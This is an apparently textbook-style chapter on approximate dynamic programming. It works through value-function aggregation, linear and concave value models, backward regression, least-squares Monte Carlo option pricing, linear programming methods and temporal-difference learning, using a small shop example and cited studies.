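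*Forward approximate dynamic programming*, a set of lecture slides by Powell (2019), describes a simulation of 2,000 driverless electric cars serving 31,560 trips in an area of 22,000 zones. The value of a car depended on the time, its zone and its battery charge. When the value function had a separate entry for every combination, profit fell during training, probably because most entries never received an observation. The program was then comparing a few noisy estimates with many initial guesses. Profit improved once Powell also kept values for larger groups of states.

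### Grouping states

Aggregation puts states into groups and keeps one value per group, assuming that the states in a group are worth nearly the same. Suppose the shopkeeper keeps one value for an empty shelf and another for a shelf with 1 or 2 units. The second unit then adds no value, so she never pays for it, whatever the two values are. At best, she orders one unit at a time, as she did after guessing W(2) too low. Grouping 0 with 1 can't give the optimal policy either, because she would fill an empty shelf only if a full shelf were worth at least 3 more than the group, and wait at stock 1 only if it were worth at most 2 more.

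Grouping does less harm when it comes after a day of exact calculation. Suppose she groups the morning stocks 1 and 2 instead, and works out the day's possible sales and their probabilities for each order before she looks up a group's value. She updates the group's value with the average of the results for its two members. The values settle at 11.25 for an empty shelf and 13.33 for the group. The value for stock 1 is 1.83 too high, but the greedy policy is still optimal. However, she has to average over demand again for every order she compares.

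Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, proved that updates like these converge. Their method draws a random state from a group, computes what value iteration would give for it, and moves the group's value a small step towards the result. If the optimal values inside each group differ by at most e, the final values are within e/(1 − γ) of the optimal ones. In the shop, e is 1.83, so the bound is 9.17, five times the actual error. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100e. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found a case where the error equals the bound, but thought such cases might be rare in practice.

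The size of the groups is a compromise. Small groups get few observations, so their values are noisy, while large groups mix states that differ. The best size also changes as data accumulate, and it differs between busy and quiet parts of the problem. George and colleagues therefore keep several tables at once, from fine to coarse. Every observation updates one entry in each table, and the estimate for a state is a weighted average of its entries. The weight of an entry is proportional to

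1 / (variance + bias²)

where the variance measures the noise in the entry and the bias is the gap between the coarse entry and the finest one.

Suppose a simulation has seen a truck driver in a small town twice, with an average value of 900 and a variance of 10,000 for that average. The surrounding region has an average of 800 from many visits, with a variance of 100. The region's estimated bias is the difference between the two averages, −100. Each average is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance plus its squared bias, so the town's weight is proportional to 1/10,000 and the region's to 1/10,100. The combined estimate is about 850. After 200 visits, the town's average might be 880 with a variance of 100, which changes the region's estimated bias to −80. The town then gets 98% of the weight, and the estimate is 879.

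This formula would be optimal if the estimates were independent, but they aren't, because all the tables use the same observations. George and colleagues derived the exact weights for comparison and found almost no difference in accuracy. They also tested the method on a single truck with 86,583 states, few enough to solve exactly. The table gives the average error over ten versions of the problem, as a percentage of the true values.

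| Estimate | Error after 20,000 iterations | Error after 50,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Full table (86,583 entries) | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| One coarser table (2,541 entries) | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| For each state, the level with the least variance | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Weighted average of all levels | 5.3% | 4.3% |

The coarser table hardly improves with more data, because most of its error comes from the grouping. The full table has a higher error at first but a lower one with enough data. The weighted average had a lower error than the other three in every version.

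### Linear value models

Grouped tables also grow too large when the state has many components that matter. A linear value model is a weighted sum of features, numbers computed from the state:

V(s) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

Here the φ's are the features and the θ's are the weights to fit. The features can be squares, logarithms or anything else, since the model only has to be linear in the weights. A grouped table is the special case with one feature per group, equal to 1 for states in the group and 0 for others. A table over combinations of features grows exponentially with the number of features, while a linear model needs one weight per feature.

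Bellman and Dreyfus, in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, used polynomials as features in 1959. They wanted to spend more computing time to save memory, which was the tighter limit on the machines of the day. For a state with one component between −1 and 1, their method works as follows:

1. Write the current value function as a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on that interval.
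2. Choose a small number of states, at points that the theory of numerical integration prescribes.
3. At each of these states, apply Bellman's equation, calculating the value of any next state from the weighted sum.
4. Compute new weights from the results, using a fixed formula, and discard the old ones.

The computer has to store only the weights between rounds. With 100 grid points per component, a table for five components has 10¹⁰ entries. A polynomial with all terms up to total degree five has 252 weights, and one with all terms up to degree ten has 3,003.

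To check the method, Bellman and Dreyfus solved a control problem with one state component, both on a grid and with polynomials. After six rounds, the answers differed by at most 0.014 at the seven states they compared, where values ranged from 0 to 8.67. This shows that the approximation errors did not build up over six rounds in a smooth problem, but problems with more components are harder. The method reduces memory use far more than computation. With five components, the same 14 evaluation points per component would require 537,824 maximisations in every round.

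### Finding and scaling features

People usually design features by hand from what they know about the problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy did this for the video game Tetris. A board has 200 squares, each full or empty, and there are seven kinds of falling piece, which allows about 10⁶¹ combinations. They described a position with two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it, which have only 4,221 possible combinations. A simple hand-written rule that used only these two features cleared 31 rows per game on average.

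As Tsitsiklis and Van Roy point out, the ideal feature would be the optimal value itself, but that is the quantity being calculated. Features must also be useful in a weighted sum. If holes in Tetris do more damage under a high wall, a weighted sum of height and holes can't express this, so the model needs their product as a third feature. Neural networks learn their own features from data.

In a decision problem, a feature also has to distinguish between the available choices. If the owner adds tomorrow's weather forecast as a feature, it adds the same amount to the value of every possible shelf, so it doesn't affect what the owner orders. The forecast multiplied by the stock of umbrellas can affect the order, because it varies with the number of umbrellas on the shelf.

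The scale of the features matters when the weights are fitted in small steps. The usual step changes each weight by the step size times the prediction error times the feature, which moves the prediction by the step size times the error times the square of the feature. If the stock is 2 kilograms, a step size of 0.025 removes a tenth of the error. If the owner records it as 2,000 grams, the same step size moves the prediction by 100,000 times the error. Powell mentions suitable step sizes from 0.00001 to a million, depending on the problem. No single step size suits a model that combines features of very different sizes, so it is best to rescale them to a similar range first. Recursive least squares avoids most of the problem because it adjusts the step for each feature automatically.

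Similar features can make the weights sensitive to small errors in the data. Between −1 and 1, for example, the curves of x⁴ and x⁶ look much alike, so such errors can shift a lot of weight from one to the other. Bellman and Dreyfus preferred Legendre polynomials to plain powers partly for accuracy and partly because their weights are easier to calculate.

### A good fit that gives a wrong order

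The simplest linear model for the shop is a straight line, with a constant and the number of units as its two features. The least-squares line, which has the smallest sum of squared errors, predicts 8.5, 11.03 and 13.57 for zero, one and two units. Its largest error is 0.47, about 4% of the value. With one unit in stock, waiting appears to be worth 11.03 and ordering 13.57 − 2 = 11.57, so the shopkeeper orders when she should wait. Her policy is now to always fill the shelf, which costs her up to 0.5.

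The linear approximation fails because it values both units at 2.53, when the first is worth 3.23 and the second 1.83. Ordering the second unit costs 2 if the van comes only to deliver it, so overvaluing it by 0.7 changes the decision from not ordering to ordering.

| Value model | W(0), W(1), W(2) | Largest error | Order at stock 0 | Order at stock 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 8.27, 11.5, 13.33 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
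| 1 and 2 units grouped | 8.27, 12.42, 12.42 | 0.92 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 units grouped | 9.88, 9.88, 13.33 | 1.62 | 2 | 1 |
| Least-squares line | 8.5, 11.03, 13.57 | 0.47 | 2 | 1 |
| Line with slope 1.8 | 9.23, 11.03, 12.83 | 0.97 | 2 | 0 |

The line with slope 1.8 gives the optimal policy, even though its largest error is twice that of the least-squares line. Any slope between 1.5 and 2 gives the same policy. Least squares fits the values regardless of which differences between them decide an order. Minimising the largest error instead wouldn't help, because the resulting line also has slope 2.53 and differs only in its constant.

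The least-squares line is too high at 0 units, too low at 1 and too high again at 2. This pattern is typical of a straight line fitted to a curve, so the square of the stock is a natural feature to add. In this tiny shop, that makes three weights for three values, so the fit is exact but saves no memory. For twenty products, the stocks and their squares take 41 weights, including the constant, in place of 3.5 billion table entries. Adding a feature for each pair of products, equal to one stock times the other, brings the total to 231 weights.

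### Marginal values

The shopkeeper could also store the value each unit adds, which is 3.23 for the first and 1.83 for the second. With one unit in stock, a second would add 1.83 but cost 2 to order, so she waits. With an empty shelf, ordering two units adds 5.07 and costs 3, a gain of 2.07, while ordering one adds 3.23 and costs 2, a gain of 1.23, so she orders two. Both decisions are right, and she can make them without knowing that an empty shelf is worth 8.27.

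Powell recommends using marginal values for resource allocation problems, such as distributing vehicles, people or stock. Deciding where to send a truck depends on how much value one more truck would add in Chicago compared with Dallas. The fleet's total value may be so large that a 1% error in it could hide these differences. Linear programming solvers also compute marginal values along with the best decision, showing how much the total would change with a little more of each resource. Powell warns that these values can be misleading when a location has no vehicles, because the solver may return the loss from having fewer than zero. Solving the problem again with one vehicle added is safer.

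### Values that rise with the state

Sometimes people know something about the shape of the value function before they have any data. The weakest such knowledge is that the value never falls as the state rises. Jiang and Powell show that this holds if, for the same decision and random event, a higher state brings at least as much reward and leads to a next state that is at least as high. The random events must also be independent of the amount held. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the classical version, which requires that a higher state today not lower the probability of exceeding any given level tomorrow. Storage costs can violate these conditions, because a shop may be worse off with more goods if it has to pay to keep them.

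Jiang and Powell's algorithm keeps a full table and corrects it after each observation. Suppose the estimates for stock levels 0, 1 and 2 are 9, 10 and 12, and a new observation raises the first to 10.5. A shelf with one unit can't be worth less than an empty one, so the algorithm raises the second estimate to 10.5 as well and leaves the third at 12. If the state has several components, one observation can correct the estimate for every state that is at least as high as the observed state in all of them, and every state that is at least as low.

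In experiments, the algorithm found good solutions with up to a hundred times less computation than exact dynamic programming. Powell reports in his slides that other machine-learning approximations reached only 60% to 80% of the optimum in early experiments, and that a plain table did poorly even after days of computing. On a clinical-trial problem, the exact method took 268 to 485 hours and the monotone table took 18 to 30. But the table has one entry per state, and Powell gives seven components as his limit for the method.

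Knowing only that values rise would not have prevented the shop's wrong order, because the least-squares line rises too. The shopkeeper also needs to know that the second unit is worth less than the first.

### Concave values

A value function is concave in the stock if each further unit adds no more than the one before. Concavity suits the data and also keeps the problem a linear programme. The owner can split the stock of soap into a first and a second unit, each with its own marginal value, and let the solver buy any amount of each between 0 and 1. Since the first is worth more, the solver buys it first without an extra constraint. If the marginal values were 1 and then 3, the solver would buy only the "second" unit and value a stock of one at 3 instead of 1. Preventing that requires whole-number variables, which make the problem slower to solve.

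*Real-time Operation of Electric Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand System Considering Power System Regulation* (2025) uses this property for a fleet of electric taxis. It approximates the value of having cars at a given place and battery level with a series of straight segments with falling slopes, so the dispatch problem stays linear when this value is added to it.

Powell and Topaloglu (2006), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Large-Scale Resource Allocation Problems*, describe how to keep each slope no higher than the one before it while learning the slopes. Suppose the current slopes are 3 and 2, and a second unit turns out to be worth 5 in a simulation. Moving the second slope halfway towards 5 gives 3.5, which is higher than the first. One remedy is to use the closest pair of slopes that doesn't rise, 3.25 and 3.25. Another is to keep the new slope and raise the first to match, giving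 3.5 and 3.5.

Both remedies have convergence proofs, but only for problems with two periods and a single kind of resource. Powell and Topaloglu used the closest-slopes method in their 2006 experiments, but Powell wrote in his 2019 slides that he could never get it to work. He found that the second remedy, levelling, works fine. An older method called CAVE, which corrects a whole range of slopes at once, converged fastest but has no convergence proof.

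Concavity also lets an algorithm store only a few points of the value function. Between two known points, a concave function can't fall below the straight line that joins them or rise above the extended lines from the neighbouring segments. Another point helps most where the gap between these limits is large. Fu and van der Schaar (2010), in *Structure-Aware Stochastic Control for Transmission Scheduling*, learned the value of a wireless transmitter's backlog this way. They proved that the post-decision value is concave in the backlog and that their method converges to within a tolerance the user sets.

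Fixed costs can make a value function non-concave. In the shop, the value of the morning stock is V = (10.33, 11.5, 13.33), so the first unit adds 1.17 and the second adds 1.83. The first adds less because with an empty shelf the shopkeeper pays 3 and starts the day with two units, but with one unit in stock she doesn't order and starts with only that one. V is the larger of the value of ordering and the value of waiting, and the larger of two concave functions need not be concave. *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations* (2026) has the same problem with deliveries of donated goods. The value is concave in the vehicle's remaining supply if the route is fixed, but generally not if the driver can change the route along the way.

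The shop's post-decision value W is still concave because averaging over random demand smooths out the dent. The dent would remain if, for example, no customers came on half the days and two came on the others. The first unit on the shelf would then be worth 2.4 and the second 2.8, and a concave model would have to value both at about 2.6. The shopkeeper's orders would not change in this case, but they might in others. When there is a fixed cost per order, it is therefore worth checking first that W is concave on a small version of the problem.

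### Adding up separate values

With many resources, the usual approach is to add up one curve per resource, which makes the model separable. For the twenty-product shop, this means 40 marginal values. The assumption is that the value of one more bar of soap doesn't depend on how much tea is on the shelf.

The true post-decision values are almost separable even though the two products share a delivery charge. The charge links the products mainly when the owner places an order, and the decision step includes it exactly. With two products, the shop is small enough to solve exactly, and the optimal policy is to fill both shelves whenever at least two units are missing in total. Valuing each product's first unit at 3.2 and its second at 1.6 gives a sum within 0.11 of the true value for all nine combinations of stock. Even the marginal values from the one-product shop, 3.23 and 1.83, give the optimal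 orders. With one unit of each product in stock, for example, the two missing units are worth 3.67 together and cost 3 with a shared van, so the owner orders both, although neither would justify the trip alone.

In other problems, the value of one resource depends on how much of another is left. An airline may sell a passenger two connecting flights, and a seat on the first is worth less if the second is full. *Dynamic Basis Function Generation for Network Revenue Management* (2025) describes the simplest model in that field, which assumes that a seat's value doesn't depend on how many seats are left on its own flight or on any other. Using a separate curve with bends for each flight lets a seat's value depend on the seats left on its own flight, but still not on those left on other flights.

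Giving every unit of a resource the same value can still be reasonable. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Planning a Ride-Sharing System using Autonomous Fleets* (2018) points out that this is exact for a single car and sensible for a small fleet in a large market, where every car is always busy. The paper gives an asymptotically optimal policy for one car but has no such result for larger fleets. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Real-time Assignment of Extraboard Transit Operators* (2026) gives each standby driver a separate value, which depends on when the driver is next available, and leaves the open shifts out of the approximate value.

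### What shape buys in large fleets

In fleet problems, the approximation can give every vehicle in a location the same value, or give each additional vehicle a lower one. If every truck in Dallas has the same value, and that value is slightly above the cost of driving there, the solver sends as many trucks as it can. Dallas then has too many, so the next estimate of their value drops and the solver sends them somewhere else. Powell and Topaloglu saw this on a problem with known demands. The policies that gave every vehicle the same value kept fluctuating and stayed well below the optimum, while those with declining values were steadier and came close to it.

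They then tested the curves on seven larger fleets, with 10 to 40 locations, 30 to 90 periods and 100 to 400 vehicles of several types. Demand was again known in advance, so a linear programme could provide an upper limit on profit. The policies earned between 97.2% and 99.8% of that limit, with the lowest figure coming from the smallest fleet. With random demand there was no such limit, but the curves did noticeably better than a common method that plans several periods ahead as if demand will equal its forecast, and replans each period.

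A single value per vehicle works better when hardly any two vehicles are alike. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming Captures Fleet Operations for Schneider National*, Simão, George and colleagues (2010) modelled more than 6,000 long-haul drivers at an American trucking company, using 15 attributes for each, including location, home town and hours already worked. Almost every combination of attributes has either one driver or none, so there is no need for a curve to describe the value of additional drivers. Most combinations never occur in the simulation, so the values have to come from grouped estimates.

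The dispatch model adds the estimated value of the driver's next situation to the profit from each load, then solves an assignment problem with up to 60,000 variables. Simão and colleagues checked the driver values for 20 combinations of home town and driver type. For each, they added ten drivers, reran the simulation, and repeated this ten times. In 18 of the 20 cases, the estimated value fell inside the 95% confidence interval from these runs. A single training run produced the values for every type of driver. Schneider used them to decide where to hire, and estimated the gain at 5 million dollars a year.

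## Fitting the values backward by regression, or by a linear program

The shopkeeper could fit a line to the true values of her one-product shop because she had already computed them. The owner of the twenty-product shop has features and 231 weights to set, but no true values to fit. She can use Bellman's equation to get approximate values instead, since one step of it turns estimates of tomorrow's values into targets for today's.

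### Stepping back from the last day

Suppose the shop will close on a known date. On the last day there is no future to estimate, so the owner can start there and work towards the present. This is backward approximate dynamic programming:

1. Draw a sample of shelves (post-decision states) for the last day. For each one, simulate the customers and record the revenue as the target.
2. Fit the weights by least squares, so that the weighted sum of features comes as close as possible to the targets. Store these weights for the last day.
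3. Step back one day and draw a new sample of shelves. For each one, simulate the customers, which gives the day's revenue and the next morning's stock.
4. Find the best order for that next morning, using the weights stored for that day. The target is the revenue plus γ times the value of this best order.
5. Fit and store the weights for the current day, then go back to step 3 until the first day.

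One simulated day per shelf can be enough, because the regression averages the random outcomes of many similar shelves. With 10,000 sampled shelves, each step backward in time requires 10,000 order decisions and one regression.

In Powell's slides on *Backward Approximate Dynamic Programming*, the backward method took 20 minutes on the clinical-trial problem and came within 1.2% of the optimum, while the exact method took 268 hours or more. On an energy storage problem, a version with a lookup table reached 99.3% of the optimum in 40 minutes, compared with 11.3 hours for the exact method. Powell had applied the method to four problems by then and reports that it worked very well on all of them.

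Errors pass from each day to the one before, as the one-product shop shows. Suppose the shopkeeper fits a straight line every day and calculates the averages exactly, so there is no sampling noise. For shelves of 0, 1 and 2 units, the true values on the last day are (0, 3, 4), and the least-squares line gives (0.33, 2.33, 4.33). The line overvalues a full shelf by 0.33, so an empty shop on the last morning seems to be worth 1.33 instead of 1. The targets for the day before are therefore (1.07, 4.27, 6.07) instead of (0.8, 4.2, 6.2). The line fitted to these targets, (1.3, 3.8, 6.3), adds further errors.

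By the contraction argument, an error in tomorrow's values changes today's targets by at most γ times as much. If each fit misses its targets by at most ε, the total error after many steps is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the error can grow by up to ε at every step. Overestimates tend to do more damage than underestimates, because the maximum in step 4 favours orders that lead to overvalued shelves.

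### Deciding when to exercise an option

Financial firms use a variant of backward regression that limits this build-up. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike price. A European put can be exercised only on its final date, while an American put can be exercised on any date until then. On each date, the holder of an American put compares the payoff from exercising now with the expected payoff from waiting. A grid over prices works when the option depends on one or two prices, but not when it depends on many.

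Longstaff and Schwartz's *Valuing American Options by Simulation* (2001) used least squares to estimate the value of waiting, and applied the method to an interest-rate option driven by 20 random factors. Stentoft's *Value function approximation or stopping time approximation* traces the use of regression and simulation for American options at least as far back as Carriere (1996).

Their paper explains the method with an example of eight simulated price paths, which *Pricing American Options by LSMC Method*, an online tutorial, recomputes step by step. The share starts at 1.00 and the strike price is 1.10. The holder can exercise on three dates, and a payment is worth 0.9418 times as much if it comes one date later.

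On date 3 the holder exercises whenever the price is below 1.10. On date 2 the price is below 1.10 on five paths (1, 3, 4, 6 and 7), and only there does the holder have a real choice. For these five, the method regresses the discounted date-3 payoff on a constant, the date-2 price x and its square. The result is

value of waiting ≈ −1.070 + 2.983x − 1.814x²

| Path | Price, date 1 | Price, date 2 | Price, date 3 | Payoff now, date 2 | Fitted value of waiting, date 2 | Decision, date 2 |
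|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 0.02 | 0.037 | wait |
| 2 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.54 | 0 | – | wait |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 0.03 | 0.046 | wait |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.118 | exercise |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 0 | – | wait |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.152 | exercise |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.26 | 0.156 | exercise |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 0 | – | wait |

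At date 1, the same procedure uses the five paths with a price below 1.10. The targets are the payments the holder would actually receive later under the rule for date 2, discounted to date 1.

| Path | Later payment, discounted | Payoff now, date 1 | Fitted value of waiting, date 1 | Decision, date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.013 | wait |
| 4 | 0.122 | 0.17 | 0.109 | exercise |
| 6 | 0.311 | 0.34 | 0.286 | exercise |
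| 7 | 0.245 | 0.18 | 0.117 | exercise |
| 8 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.153 | exercise |

The holder therefore receives 0.17, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.22 on four separate paths on date 1, 0.07 on path 3 on date 3, and nothing on the other three paths. Discounting these payments to the start and averaging over all eight paths gives a price of 0.1144, compared with 0.0564 for the European put, which pays only on date 3.

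Longstaff and Schwartz use the fitted curve only to decide whether to exercise or wait, and carry the actual payments back. On path 1, the curve on date 2 puts the value of waiting at 0.037, but the holder ends up with nothing, so the target for date 1 is 0. An error in the curve matters only if it changes a decision. On path 6, the fitted value on date 2 could be 0.17 too low or too high without any effect. Wrong decisions are most likely when exercising and waiting are worth nearly the same, in which case they lose little value.

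If the method carried fitted values back, every error in the curve would enter the next regression. The curve is also unreliable outside the range of prices used to fit it. At 1.22, the price of path 8 on date 2, the curve gives −0.13, although an option cannot be worth less than zero.

The same idea works for other problems with an end date. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a set of draft lecture notes, recommends storing the later decision rules instead of the later values, and simulating those rules to the end to obtain each target. The targets then reflect the rewards those rules actually produce, including the effects of their mistakes. However, the simulations are longer, and the targets are noisier because each one depends on the random events along a whole path.

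Actual payments still give a biased estimate if the same paths are used to fit the curve and to price the option. On path 8, waiting after date 1 pays nothing, and this zero, one of the five targets, pulls the curve down far enough that the holder exercises. Refitted without path 8, the curve puts the value of waiting at 0.224, slightly above the 0.22 from exercising, so the holder would wait and receive nothing. Using a curve fitted to the other paths for every path's decisions would lower the price from 0.1144 to 0.0885. *Leave-one-out least squares Monte Carlo algorithm* (2018) makes this correction without simulating new paths. It also shows that the bias is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of paths, which explains why it is so large with three features and five paths.

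Practical calculations use far more paths. With 100,000 paths and 50 exercise dates a year, the tutorial prices a one-year put with a strike price of 40 on a share that costs 36. The American put is worth 4.48, with a standard error of 0.009, compared with 3.84 for the European put and 4 from exercising immediately. Better features can also improve the estimate. *Finite Difference Solution Ansatz approach in Least-Squares Monte Carlo* (2023) solves a one-dimensional version of the problem on a grid and uses the solution as a feature in the regression.

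### Problems with no end date

Many problems have no last day to start from. For these, fitted value iteration keeps one set of weights instead of one per day. The owner starts with any weights, samples shelves, computes targets from the current weights, refits, and repeats until the weights hardly change. In effect, she works backward from a very distant closing date.

In the one-product shop, the repeated straight-line fits settle at (9.17, 11.67, 14.17). The largest error is 0.9, about twice that of a line fitted once to the true values. The result also depends heavily on the sample. If the shopkeeper samples only shelves with 0 and 1 unit, the line passes exactly through both targets, and she extends it to estimate the value of a full shelf. The values then settle at (13.6, 16.8, 20).

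| Method | W(0), W(1), W(2) | Largest error | Apparent value of an empty shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 8.27, 11.5, 13.33 | 0 | 10.33 |
| Line fitted once to the true values | 8.5, 11.03, 13.57 | 0.47 | 10.57 |
| Repeated fits, all three shelves | 9.17, 11.67, 14.17 | 0.9 | 11.17 |
| Repeated fits, shelves 0 and 1 only | 13.6, 16.8, 20 | 6.67 | 17 |

All three rows lead to the policy of always filling the shelf, whose true value from an empty shop is 10. In the last row, the policy goes straight to the one shelf that the shopkeeper never sampled, and the inflated value of that shelf raises all the other values. She could detect the problem by simulating the policy, which would earn 10 instead of the predicted 17.

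The sample therefore has to include the states that the resulting policy visits, which the owner doesn't know in advance. A common remedy is to run the new policy, add the states it reaches to the sample, and fit again. For problems with a goal, such as parking a car, the lecture notes warn that the sample must contain goal states with their values fixed correctly, or the estimates can drift. Even with a broad sample, repeated fitting can diverge, so that the weights grow without limit.

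Fitted Q-iteration applies the same procedure to action values. Its input is a batch of records, each with a state, a decision, the reward and the next state. The target for a record is the reward plus γ times the highest current action value in the next state. This requires no model, but the batch must include enough different decisions. The lecture notes describe a car that used this method to learn to follow a course marked by GPS points. It learned only from real driving data, and the program chose among five steering angles.

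### Bellman's equation as a linear program

The linear programming route finds all the weights at once, without repeated fitting. Vijay Desai (2012), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Large Scale Systems*, credits the exact version to Manne in 1960. For a problem with rewards, it is:

minimise Σ ν(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every state s and decision a

The weights ν(s) are positive and add up to 1. Any table that satisfies the constraints is at least as high as its own update in value iteration. Further updates never raise it, and they converge to the true values, so the table is at least as high as the true values in every state. The true values also satisfy the constraints, so they are the lowest such table and solve the linear program for any choice of weights.

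The linear program for the one-product shop has three variables and six constraints. With twenty products, it has 3.5 billion variables and 3.7 × 10¹⁵ constraints. The reduced program, which Schweitzer and Seidmann introduced in 1985, replaces V(s) with a weighted sum of features. This leaves only the feature weights as variables, but the number of constraints stays the same.

When the value function is restricted to a straight line in the morning stock, the shop's reduced linear program gives V = (11, 12.5, 14), while the true values are (10.33, 11.5, 13.33). The program's constraints keep the line on or above the true values everywhere, and here it is up to 1 too high. Its greedy policy is still optimal, mainly because the shopkeeper works out one day's sales exactly before she uses the line. Any line with a slope below 1.67 would also give an optimal policy.

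De Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, proved a limit on the error. Let ε be the largest error of the best possible weighted sum of the features, and suppose that one feature is a constant. Their basic bound follows in three steps:

1. Add a constant k to that best sum. The result is at least V − ε + k everywhere, and its update is at most V + γ(ε + k).
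2. The constraints therefore hold if k − ε is at least γ(ε + k). The smallest such k is ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).
3. The raised sum is then at most ε + k = 2ε/(1 − γ) above V. The program's solution has an average, weighted by ν, that is no higher, and it is never below V.

The average error of the solution, weighted by ν, is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the shop, the best line misses the true values by 0.17, so the bound is 1.67, and the actual average error with equal weights is 0.78. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times the error of the best sum. De Farias and Van Roy also proved a stronger version that allows large errors in remote states, such as very long queues. It requires a feature or combination of features that is large in those states and tends to shrink from one step to the next under every policy.

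The choice of ν can change the answer, unlike in the exact program, because a model with few weights has to give up accuracy in some states to gain it in others. The owner should make ν largest in the states that matter to her, which are usually those that a good policy visits often.

No solver can handle 3.7 × 10¹⁵ constraints, so she has to sample them. This can work because only a few constraints determine the solution. In the shop, two of the six do, one for each weight. De Farias and Van Roy later showed that the number of sampled constraints needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states, if the constraints are drawn from a suitable distribution. The ideal distribution depends on the optimal policy, which she doesn't know.

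If the shopkeeper's sample omits the constraint for a full shelf, the solution falls to (10, 11.25, 12.5), below the true values in all three states. If it omits the three constraints for an empty shelf and ν favours low stocks, the program has no solution, because a steeper line always gives a lower total. De Farias and Van Roy therefore also put limits on the weights.

### Allowing some violations

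The rule that the model must never be below the true values can distort the model when there are few features, because a single state that the policy almost never visits can force the whole model upwards. Desai's smoothed program lets the model break each constraint by some amount, but limits the average violation to a budget θ. The average uses a second set of state weights, ideally based on how often the optimal policy visits each state. With θ = 0, the smoothed program is the same as the ordinary reduced program.

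In the shop, a budget of 0.1 with equal weights gives several equally good lines. One of them, (10.25, 11.75, 13.25), is within 0.25 of the true values in every state, while the ordinary program was off by as much as 1. But each further 0.1 at first lowers the average value by another 0.75, so a large budget makes the line far too low. Desai tested a range of budgets by simulating the resulting policies. The smoothed program improved on the ordinary one by an order of magnitude in Tetris and did substantially better on a network of queues. Its error guarantee is never worse than the ordinary program's and is sometimes much stronger. However, its values are no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on what any policy can earn.

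### Which method suits which problem

The choice depends mostly on whether the problem has an end date and on what the simulator can do.

| Method | Suitable problems | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Backward regression | A fixed end date, or conditions that change over time | A simulator that can start in any state on any date |
| Least-squares Monte Carlo | Choosing when to stop, if waiting or stopping doesn't affect the random process | Complete simulated paths from the starting state |
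| Fitted value iteration | No end date and stable conditions | A simulator that can start in any state |
| Fitted Q-iteration | The same, with few possible decisions | A varied batch of recorded transitions |
| Reduced linear program | Features whose expected next value is easy to calculate | A full model |

The option holder can reuse the same paths for every date because exercising doesn't move the share price, but the shopkeeper can't because every order changes the next morning's stock. Backward regression also suits problems such as planning water releases hour by hour over a few days. Pourahmadi and Boomsma (2022) fit a linear model of post-decision values for this problem in *Approximate dynamic programming for profit estimation of connected hydro reservoirs*.

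The linear program needs a full model because each constraint contains an average over all the random outcomes. Replacing this average with a separate constraint for each simulated outcome would make the values too high, because they would have to be high enough for the luckiest outcome. In the one-product shop, this would put the value of an empty shelf at 25 instead of 10.33, as if the shopkeeper could choose how many customers came. If she has only a simulator, she can average many draws for each constraint, which takes longer and leaves some noise. If the simulator always starts from the same opening stock, she can't choose which states to sample and has to learn from the states her policy reaches.

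## Fitting the values forward by simulating the policy

A real shop, or a simulator that always opens with the same stock, only runs forward. The owner can still learn from it by using her current value estimates to choose each morning's order and correcting those estimates as the results come in.

The main advantage of a forward run is that it visits only the states that the policy leads to. Under the optimal policy in the one-product shop, the shelf after ordering holds 2 units on 60% of days and 1 unit on 40%, and is never empty. In the twenty-product shop, most of the 3.5 billion possible shelf states would hardly ever occur. Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, thinks it plausible that a model fitted to a simulation will be most accurate in the states that come up most often, and that this will improve the policy.

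The drawback is that the policy determines which data are collected, and it is computed from the estimates that those data should correct. Suppose the shopkeeper starts with an empty shelf and a table of zeros. Every order costs money and seems to bring in nothing, so she orders nothing. With nothing to sell, she earns 0, which matches her estimate for an empty shelf. She therefore never changes the estimate, and the shelf stays empty.

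### The temporal-difference update

The basic method corrects one estimate a day:

1. After the van has left, note the number of units on the shelf, y.
2. At the end of the day, note the revenue r′.
3. The next morning, choose an order a′ for the new stock s′, and note the new shelf y′.
4. Compute the temporal difference, δ = r′ + γ[c(s′, a′) + W(y′)] − W(y), where c is minus the cost of the order.
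5. Replace W(y) by W(y) + αδ, where the step size α is a number between 0 and 1.

The first part of δ, the target, combines one day of real revenue with the current estimate for the next stock level. Researchers call this use of an estimate bootstrapping. Suppose the shopkeeper starts the day with 2 units, and her estimates for 0, 1 and 2 units are 8.8, 10.4 and 12, which already lead to the optimal orders.

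| Customers | Chance | Revenue | Next shelf, after any order | Target | Temporal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 9.6 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 12.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 8 | 2, after paying 3 | 15.2 | 3.2 |

If two customers come and α is 0.1, the estimate for a full shelf rises from 12 to 12.32. The targets average 12.36, the value an exact update would give, even though she doesn't know the probabilities. Once the estimates are correct for the policy, the temporal differences still vary from day to day but average zero, so she can check the estimates during the run. Powell recommends comparing the targets with the estimates and looking for a persistent bias.

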